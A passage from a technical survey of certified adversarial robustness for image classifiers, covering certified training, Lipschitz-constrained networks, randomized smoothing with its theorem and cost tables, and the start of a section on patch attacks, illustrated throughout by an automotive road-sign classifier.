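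Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos object that even this comparison picks one setting per method, and that the chosen setting often favours certified accuracy over ordinary accuracy. They instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. No method was best everywhere. SABR did better when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP did better when certified accuracy mattered most. Like *CTBENCH*, they conclude that the field has advanced less than its papers suggest, especially at larger budgets.

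Similar caution applies to AD-CERT's small lead. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist at 2/255 with their own teacher and settings, it reached a certified accuracy of 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's published figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap. A half-point difference between two methods therefore gives a manufacturer little reason to choose one over the other. The standard-width network that Konstantin Kaulen tested for the 2026 verification competition also beats AD-CERT at 2/255, by about four points in ordinary accuracy and one point in certified accuracy.

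The mixed methods also rely on branch and bound for their best figures, which is too slow to run on the road-sign classifier while the car is driving. De Palma notes that networks trained purely on a bound are easy to certify with the same bound. An interval check is fast enough for the car, but the manufacturer might have to accept accuracy closer to the table's first row.

### A certificate from the margin alone

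A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If F(x) is the list of scores for image x, and L is its Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 distances, then

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

This turns the margin into a certificate. Suppose a change of size ε moves the top score by a and a rival's score by b. The margin changes by a − b, whose size is at most √2 × √(a² + b²). The square root of a² + b² is at most the length of the whole change in scores, which is at most L × ε. So the margin can fall by at most √2 × L × ε, and the answer is certain to stay the same if

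margin > √2 × L × ε.

The certified radius is therefore the margin over the runner-up divided by (√2 × L). Some certifiers use a separate Lipschitz constant for each margin. Murray states the check this way, as margin > L × ε, which needs no √2 because L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself.

Suppose the road-sign classifier has L = 1 and its two highest scores for a crop are 2.1 for "speed limit 30" and 1.3 for "speed limit 80". The margin is 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The smallest change in scores that closes this gap lowers the first score by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.4. Its length is √(0.4² + 0.4²), which is also about 0.57.

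On a 32×32 colour crop, this radius covers every change of up to 2.6/255 per value. The specification for the road-sign classifier required 2/255, or an ℓ2 radius of about 0.43, so this crop passes, as does any other with a margin above 0.62. Because engineers can compute L before release, the car can check each crop with one subtraction and one division, using scores it has already computed. Mangal and colleagues consider Lipschitz certifiers ideal for checking images during use for this reason.

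### Finding the Lipschitz constant

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can lengthen the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of W's spectral norm, its largest singular value. A ReLU never lengthens a difference. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives a valid L for the whole network.

On ordinary networks this product is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both values unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a spectral norm of 2 and the product is 4. For the crop with a margin of 0.8, using the product reduces the certified radius from 0.57 to 0.14. If each of ten layers adds a factor of two in this way, the product is 1,024 times too large. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin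 Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks as vacuous.

A large margin does not make up for a large Lipschitz constant (L). Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

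The calculation must also not underestimate L. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Gram iteration avoids this error because it approaches the true value from above.

### Layers that preserve length

The simplest way to get L = 1 is to divide each layer's matrix by its spectral norm. In the two-layer example, this leaves the certified radius at 0.14. The product of the norms falls from 4 to 1, but the scores shrink by the same factor, so the margin falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The first layer now leaves one value unchanged and cuts the other to a quarter, and the second layer does the reverse. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies these ideas to object detection, notes that limiting only the largest singular value also weakens the gradients that training depends on.

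Orthogonal matrices solve both problems. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so all its singular values are 1 and no layer wastes part of the signal. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to train such layers:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. It only gets close, so L is not exactly 1.
- A formula converts freely adjustable numbers into an orthogonal matrix every time the network runs. For example, for any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal.
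- The training algorithm starts with orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

The choice of nonlinear function between layers also matters. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, losing the information they carried. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort small groups of values or take absolute values, both of which preserve the vector's length.

Attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so the output can change faster as the input grows. A manufacturer therefore cannot turn an ordinary vision transformer into a Lipschitz network just by rescaling its layers. Researchers have built modified versions of attention with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

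### Training for large margins

A network with L = 1 can still give useless certificates if its margins are tiny. GloRo networks, the abstaining classifiers that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, deal with this by adding one extra class, "abstain", with the score

runner-up's score + √2 × L × ε.

The network answers only if its top score exceeds the abstain score, which happens exactly when the certificate holds. With scores of 2.1 and 1.3, L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the abstain score is 1.3 + √2 × 1 × 0.5 ≈ 2.01, so the network answers. At ε = 0.6 the abstain score is 2.15, so the network abstains. Abstentions count as errors during training, so ordinary training methods favor larger margins relative to L. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not help, because L would also grow tenfold.

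### Billion-parameter networks

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most a few hundred million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of one and two billion parameters. Murray cites this work as evidence that Lipschitz certification now extends to very large models.

Hu and colleagues' design avoids the convolutions that image networks normally use to combine neighbouring pixels, because orthogonal convolutions take a lot of computation. Each block instead multiplies the values at every position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them one position sideways, up or down, and undoes the first multiplication. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the results. Shifting preserves lengths, and Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around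 edges, the only convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts, possibly with a change of sign.

They trained separate networks for two ℓ2 radii on ImageNet. A dash means that they give no result.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary / certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Ordinary / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
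| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The gain is large at a radius of 1 but less impressive at 36/255, where the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than a BRONet about one-twentieth its size that trained on extra generated images. LipNeXt trained without such images on ImageNet, so it may have room to improve. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network kept improving results, but adding layers beyond 64 did not.

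These radii are small for ImageNet. On a 224×224 colour image, brightening every value by one grey level is an ℓ2 change of 1.52, which exceeds even the larger radius.

On CIFAR-10 the guarantees are more useful. A LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On a 32×32 image, the larger radius covers all changes of up to 1.95/255 per value, almost the 2/255 budget at which AD-CERT certifies 65.08%. AD-CERT certifies more images, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 13 points lower. The LipNeXt certificate also covers larger changes to a few pixels, which AD-CERT's does not.

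### Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Many researchers believe that robustness and ordinary accuracy inherently conflict. Mangal and colleagues trace this view to several papers from 2018 and 2019, including one in which Tsipras and colleagues proved that the two conflict in a simple statistical model. Mangal and colleagues object that the classes in that model overlap, so two identical inputs can have different correct labels, and no classifier could be both robust and fully accurate.

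If images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a robust and accurate classifier exists. Leino proved in 2023 that for at least one such classifier, the certified radius computed from the margin and L alone is exactly right for every image. Two-class linear classifiers have this property, as in the two-pixel example from the first section. Mangal and colleagues concede that the proof does not show how to train such a network, and that the network may need to be much larger than one that is merely robust.

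Later results give their view some support. In 2021, a leading orthogonal network reached 74.6% ordinary accuracy and 61.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt has since reached 92.7% and 81.7%. Larger networks and more training data explain much of the improvement. Ordinary and certified accuracy could not have risen this far together if the conflict between them were as severe as it appeared in the early networks.

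Certifying against larger perturbations still lowers ordinary accuracy substantially, though. LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet is 16 points lower when the target radius is 1 than when it is 0.14. At larger perturbations, AD-CERT also has much lower ordinary accuracy than its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same layers.

| Data set and budget | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy | Loss in points |
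|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 19.9 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified figure in the first comparison is 40.39%, while the best adversarially trained network scores 73.71% under attack. Some of the difficulty at this radius may be unavoidable because a small share of attacked images no longer clearly show their original class, but these images are too few to explain a gap this large. The rest probably comes from weak bounds and limited training methods, and nobody has yet shown that larger networks will close it.

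Some engineers avoid losing accuracy by leaving the classifier unchanged. Zhang and colleagues add a detector that refuses images with suspiciously small margins, so the classifier keeps its ordinary accuracy on the images the detector accepts. However, the detector also refuses unaltered images. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one of their detectors refused 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images for an ordinary network and 32.2% for an adversarially trained one.

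### Signs that training has failed

A network that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust. If the road-sign classifier always outputs "speed limit 30", a verifier can certify every crop at any budget, and L is zero. With 43 equally common classes, its ordinary, attacked and certified accuracy would all be about 2.3%. Ordinary accuracy near the level of guessing is therefore the clearest sign of this collapse, and it usually means the engineer raised the budget too quickly or gave the bounds too much weight. A supplier who counted certified crops without checking whether the answers were right could report 100% for this classifier.

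In the opposite failure, ordinary accuracy is high but certified accuracy is close to zero. Melis and colleagues produced this failure on TinyImageNet by lowering the weight α on the interval loss from 0.05 to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply because the bounds had become too loose to prove robustness. An engineer who tracked only ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack would have thought the network was still improving.

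A low certified accuracy can mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier's bounds are loose, and an attack helps to tell which. If the attack succeeds on most images, the network needs to change. If it fails on most, loose bounds are the more likely cause, and a stronger verifier or a larger α may help. AD-CERT's final CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 is a successful example. Its accuracy is 36.69% under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point.

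Large networks can also overfit. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt without adding data, ordinary accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. Adding generated images to the training set reversed the fall.

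## Certifying a classifier by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any network, whereas certified training and Lipschitz design restrict the network to make a proof possible. It certifies the result of a vote. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the image can shift the vote by only a limited amount, regardless of how the network works, so a large enough majority guarantees that such a change won't alter the answer. The method needs many network runs per image, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

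### The smoothed classifier

The existing network is the base classifier, f. The noise is Gaussian, which means that each of the 3,072 values in a road-sign crop gets its own random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c has the highest probability.

This noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 32×32 crop has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, while the certified radii below are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the attacker's change.

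A network trained only on clean images usually does badly on these noisy ones, and the vote then has no clear winner. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with the same level of noise. The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but one that classifies noisy images poorly gets small radii or none.

### The theorem and its proof

Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible one. Suppose f returns "stop" on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. Then

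g(x′) = "stop" for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29. The radius grows with the noise level and the size of the majority.

The proof uses nothing about f except its vote share at x, so it has to allow for the worst classifier with that share. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst classifier labels as "stop" a region that holds a share p of the original cloud but as little as possible of the moved one. To build it, start with the points where the original cloud is densest relative to the moved cloud, and keep adding points until the region holds a share p. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The region is therefore everything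 on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

The boundary lies σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the share of copies on the "stop" side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.989, a change of size 0.5 can cut the vote for "stop" to 90% at worst, and a change of size 1 can cut it to 61%.

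The theorem's worst case is a linear classifier, so the radius it gives is exact for linear classifiers. The two-pixel classifier from the first section has a margin of 2 at (1, 0.25), and noise with σ = 0.5 gives that margin a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The classifier therefore assigns Φ(2/2.5), or 78.8%, of noisy inputs to the first class. The certified radius is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the earlier calculation.

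The certified radius is the largest that can be proved from the vote share alone. But real networks are not linear, so they often withstand larger perturbations than the theorem guarantees. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images and within twice that radius for 53%.

A fuller version of the theorem also uses the runner-up's share:

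radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(winner's share) − Φ⁻¹(runner-up's share)).

If "stop" gets 60% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, this formula gives a certified radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.13 from the simpler formula. Most implementations still use the simpler one because it requires estimating only the top class's share of the votes.

### Predicting and certifying

Nobody can compute a neural network's exact vote share, because that would require running the network on every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues estimate the share by sampling, using one procedure for prediction and another for certification.

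To predict, the program classifies perhaps 100 noisy copies of the image and counts the votes for the top two classes. It answers only if the probability of a split at least that uneven would be at most α, the error rate, were the two classes equally likely. Otherwise it abstains. At α = 0.001, it answers on a split of 70 to 30 but abstains on 60 to 40. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

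Certification takes more copies:

1. Classify a small batch, such as 100 copies, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a large new batch, such as 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share, which exceeds that share with a probability of at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

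The second batch has to be new because a class that wins one batch may have won partly by luck, and counting those votes again would overstate its share.

Suppose the road-sign classifier uses σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a crop "stop". The observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.145, far more than the 0.43 its specification requires.

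Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because the sample may have missed a few losing votes by chance. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on the winning class's probability is α^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all voting "stop" | Lower bound on the share | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
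| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each further tenfold increase in work adds less to the radius. Beyond a certain point, only more noise can make the radius larger.

The certificate applies to g, the ideal vote over all possible noise, but the running program only samples that vote. On an altered crop inside the radius, the program may still abstain or, with probability at most α, give a different answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit abstention by choosing a change just inside the radius that brings the vote close to one half.

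### Removing the noise before classifying

Training a network on noisy images takes time and tends to make it less accurate. Salman and colleagues proposed placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the certificate stays valid. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one made of a denoiser and a classifier together.

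In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators trained to recover pictures from inputs of the form √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, where a falls as the noise gets stronger. Dividing by √a turns this input into the image plus noise of variance (1 − a)/a. The program finds the value of a for which (1 − a)/a = σ², scales the noisy copy by √a, runs the diffusion model once and classifies the result. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so the program must halve the radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Omitting this step would double the reported radius.

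Image generators normally remove noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step worked better for certification, because repeated denoising added details that sometimes belonged to another class.

They used a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and ran the certification on 1,000 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy at each radius. The figure at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

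| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture. The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. With 10,000 copies, that limit is 0.80 at σ = 0.25, 1.60 at σ = 0.5 and 3.20 at σ = 1. Each row describes a different classifier, so a buyer who is quoted 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 29.5% at radius 2 will not get both results from the one they install.

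### Results on ImageNet from 2019 to 2026

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At the time, they knew of no other certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Diffusion denoising raised the certified share to 71.1% and accuracy on unaltered images to 82.8%. Part of that gain probably comes from a much stronger classifier trained on extra data.

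*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of smoothing after the denoising and raised the best certified accuracy at the larger radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

Recent work has tried to avoid the choice between rows in the table above. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. This is risky, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes the same noise before and after the attacker's change, and the change might alter the choice of noise. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate is still valid if the noise level stays constant throughout the certified region. They guarantee this by smoothing the network that chooses the noise level as well:

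1. One smoothed classifier picks a noise level for the image, with a certified radius for that choice.
2. Another smoothed classifier uses that noise level to classify the image, with its own certified radius.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error rates add up.

The next table gives certified accuracy followed by accuracy on unaltered images. The top two rows use the best noise level for each radius, so the classifier changes from column to column. Dual smoothing and multiscale smoothing (an earlier way to vary the noise) each use one classifier for all radii.

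| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (2019) | 49% / 67% | 37% / 57% | 29% / 57% | 19% / 44% |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 71.1% / 82.8% | 54.3% / 77.1% | 38.1% / 77.1% | 29.5% / 60.0% |
| Multiscale smoothing | 55.8% / 75.0% | 41.0% / 75.0% | 30.8% / 75.0% | 25.2% / 75.0% |
| Dual smoothing (2026) | 60.6% / 74.0% | 48.0% / 74.0% | 33.6% / 74.0% | 17.0% / 74.0% |

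The 44% in the top row comes from Carlini and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues' summary lists σ = 0.5 and 57% accuracy for the radius of 2, but this must be a mistake, because 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91.

Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing improves on multiscale smoothing by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the three smaller radii. These are relative gains, equal to between 3 and 7 percentage points. In their tests, diffusion denoising with a fixed σ of 0.5 beat dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5. It certified 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 and was 74.4% accurate on unaltered images. Dual smoothing was better only at a radius of 2, where the fixed noise level certified nothing. Dual smoothing may suit a buyer who needs one classifier for a wide range of radii, but a fixed noise level looks like the better choice for a single stated budget, which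 is what a standard would probably set.

### Why ℓ∞ guarantees shrink on large images

Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 certificates, which can be converted to ℓ∞ certificates by dividing the radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. Other kinds of noise suit other measures, such as uniform noise for ℓ1, so it was reasonable to hope that some kind would work well for ℓ∞.

In 2020, three groups, led by Yang, Blum and Kumar, showed that smoothing has a limit for ℓp measures with large p. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) summarises their results. Smoothing cannot certify a radius that grows faster than d^(1/p − 1/2), where d is the number of input dimensions, and also keep high accuracy. For ℓ∞, 1/p is zero, so the limit shrinks as 1/√d. Going from a 32×32 image to a 224×224 one reduces the limit to a seventh of its size.

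Gaussian smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 3.04 to cover every ℓ∞ change of 2/255 on a 224×224 colour image. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius requires noise with a σ of at least 0.80. For 8/255, the required σ is 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. On a 32×32 crop, a σ of 0.11 could be enough for 2/255.

Cohen and colleagues point out that large images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a network can average the noise away. Carlini and colleagues' results support this. At σ = 1, their ImageNet classifier got 60.0% of photographs right with 1,000 possible classes, while one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers got 49.5% right with ten. But nobody has shown a useful classifier at σ = 3.2.

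Mohapatra and colleagues found a possible way around the limit. The 2020 results apply to certificates that use only the vote share at x. A certificate that also uses the gradient of the vote share, meaning how fast it changes as the image moves, rules out many of the worst-case classifiers in the proof. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that knowing all the derivatives of the vote share would give the exact safe region for Gaussian smoothing, except for images where no class wins half the votes. In practice they used only the gradient, which takes extra sampling to estimate. It enlarged ℓ1 radii substantially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but ℓ2 radii only slightly, and it improved ℓ∞ radii somewhat on CIFAR-10. These gains are too small to make smoothing a practical source of ℓ∞ guarantees on large images.

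### What a certificate costs to compute

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies, and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Predicting the class of an ImageNet image from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

Diffusion models make certification slower. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. They report 1.5 seconds per image for their ImageNet system. If that figure applies to each noisy copy, a certificate from 10,000 copies takes about four hours. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies, Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds for dual smoothing.

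A modest specification needs far fewer copies. The road-sign classifier needs a radius of 0.43, which at σ = 0.5 requires a lower bound of 81% on the vote share. With an error rate of 0.001, 93 votes out of 100 would establish that bound. An A100 processing 825 copies a second would take just over a tenth of a second, but a car's computer is slower. Many crops would also not get 93 votes under such heavy noise. At σ = 0.25 the image is less noisy, but the car would need at least 165 copies, all in agreement.

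Other methods stop sampling once further votes would hardly change the radius. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) tested two of these methods in *RRISE*, using CIFAR-10 and a maximum of 10,000 copies. At their looser settings, the methods used about 2,400 and 2,800 copies on average, and the share of images certified at any positive radius barely changed.

### Predicting the vote instead of holding it

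RRISE, Park and colleagues' own method, does all the sampling before release:

1. For every training image, classify up to 10,000 noisy copies and record the vote shares.
2. Train a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image in a single run.
3. On separate calibration images, compare the surrogate's predicted top share with a sampled lower bound. Choose an offset large enough that, for a stated fraction of these images, the prediction minus the offset is no higher than the bound.
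4. In use, run the surrogate once, subtract the offset and put the result into Cohen and colleagues' formula.

If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.97 and the offset is 0.02, the certificate uses 0.95, which gives a radius of 0.82 at σ = 0.5. Compared with classifying 10,000 noisy copies per image, the method saves more computation than its preparation uses after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

RRISE's guarantee is much weaker than Cohen and colleagues'. Ordinary smoothing has an error rate of 0.1% for any image, including one chosen by an attacker, because the only randomness is the noise the program adds. RRISE's error rate is an average over images that resemble the calibration images. An attacker who alters a crop or picks unusual signs breaks that assumption. Park and colleagues warn that the system may need recalibration when its images change.

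Their main comparison also allows a failure rate of 25%. Lower failure rates need larger offsets, so only a small radius can be certified. The table shows the largest radius that RRISE could certify if the surrogate predicted a share of 100%, calculated from the average offsets that Park and colleagues report.

| Allowed failure rate | CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.25) | CIFAR-100 (σ = 0.10) | Tiny ImageNet (σ = 0.10) |
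|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.19 | None | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.06 | None | None |

Park and colleagues report that RRISE certifies almost as many images as sampling does, for example 33.91% against 34.75% on CIFAR-100. The RRISE figure is the same at all four failure rates, even where the offset leaves no image with a positive radius. The reported accuracies therefore seem to have been computed without the offset, so they are not good evidence that RRISE matches sampling.

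Another problem is that RRISE certifies the smoothed classifier, but the car would use the surrogate's answers. If someone slightly alters a certified crop, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, but the surrogate is an ordinary network and could give a different one. RRISE may be useful for quickly estimating how robust ordinary images are, but a manufacturer should not treat its radii as equivalent to radii obtained by sampling.

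In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with a calculation. They treat most of the network as linear near the image, calculate how the noise would spread its scores, and sample votes from the resulting distribution. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times faster than sampling with the network. They offer a theoretical justification, but their confidence bound covers only the random error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the error in the approximation itself. The approximation assumes small noise, but the noise used in smoothing is large.

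### Verification, Lipschitz design and smoothing compared

The table sets smoothing beside the two approaches from the previous sections. Accuracies are certified first, then ordinary.

| | Verification with certified training | Lipschitz design | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, in exact arithmetic | Certain, in exact arithmetic | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% per image |
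| Usual measure | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Network | A few million parameters, trained for certification | Up to two billion parameters, in special layers | Any; 857 million parameters for diffusion denoising on ImageNet |
| Cost per certificate | Seconds to minutes, or about two network runs with intervals alone | One network run | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 network runs |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.0% / 83.5% at ℓ∞ 2/255 | 55.8% / 92.7% at ℓ2 0.42 | 65.5% / 91.2% at ℓ2 0.5 |
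| Larger data sets | TinyImageNet: 28.2% / 40.1% at ℓ∞ 1/255 | ImageNet: 22.4% / 41.0% at ℓ2 1 | ImageNet: 54.3% / 77.1% at ℓ2 1 |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the best Lipschitz network at the same radius and is far more accurate on unaltered images. It can use the strongest available classifier, while the other approaches require one built under tight restrictions.

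The CIFAR-10 row is the most relevant to road signs because the images are the same size. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change of 2/255 on a 32×32 image, so the smoothed classifier withstands all such changes on at least 65.5% of images. That is within a point of the best verified network's result, and the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy is almost eight points higher. However, it benefited from pretraining on a much larger collection of photographs. Without that pretraining, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% of images, with an ordinary accuracy of 85.9%.

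For a test set, the manufacturer can use any of the three methods, and smoothing would probably give the best combination of figures. Certifying every crop on the road is harder. A Lipschitz network needs only one run per crop and its certificates have no chance of error, but it certifies fewer crops. Smoothing might manage with a few hundred runs per crop, but a 0.1% error rate per certificate would then add up over thousands of signs.

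## Patches, rotations, lighting and weather

The specification for the road-sign classifier left out stickers, tilted signs and raindrops because no useful ℓp budget includes them. Engineers can still prove guarantees for many such changes by describing each with its own parameters, such as the size of a sticker or the angle of a rotation.

### Why pixel budgets fail here

A 32×32 crop might show a "no entry" sign, a red disc with a centred white horizontal bar 20 pixels long, where the green and blue values each differ by 0.8 between the red and white paint. Turning the sign by 5° tilts the bar but leaves the disc unchanged. At x pixels from the centre, each long edge of the bar moves up or down by x × tan 5°, or 0.087x pixels, so the green and blue values beside it change by about 0.07x. At the ends of the bar, where x is 9.5, the change is 0.66, or 170/255. The ℓ2 size of the change, counting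 both edges and both colour channels, is about 3.6.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.66 would let an attacker turn every crop into the same grey. An ℓ2 budget of 3.6 would let an attacker change every value by 16/255, twice the amount that turned a "30" at dusk into an "80".

A 5×5-pixel sticker is about 9 cm wide on a 60 cm sign that fills the crop. It can change 25 pixels from black to white, which alters 75 color values and gives a perturbation of size 1 in ℓ∞ and 8.7 in ℓ2. But the sticker leaves 97.6% of the pixels unchanged, and the rotation depends only on its angle. The certificates below rely on these limits.

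### How a patch attack works

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that makes classifiers output a chosen class in almost any scene. They pasted a patch onto random photographs at random places, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels by gradient steps to raise the average log-probability of that class. In one test, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch was on the table.

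The attacker does not need to know the scene and can share the patch online for others to print. Brown and colleagues also tested the patch on a phone app whose network they had not used in training, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) found that a patch covering 3% of the image made a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassify 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper gives two reasons. Each of the network's final local features depends on a 483×483-pixel area, so a small patch can influence most of them. The network then averages these features, so a few extreme values can determine its answer.

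### Limiting what the patch can reach

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, classify an image from narrow strips:

1. Keep one vertical strip of the image, hide everything else and classify what is left.
2. Repeat for every position of the strip, wrapping around at the edge.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

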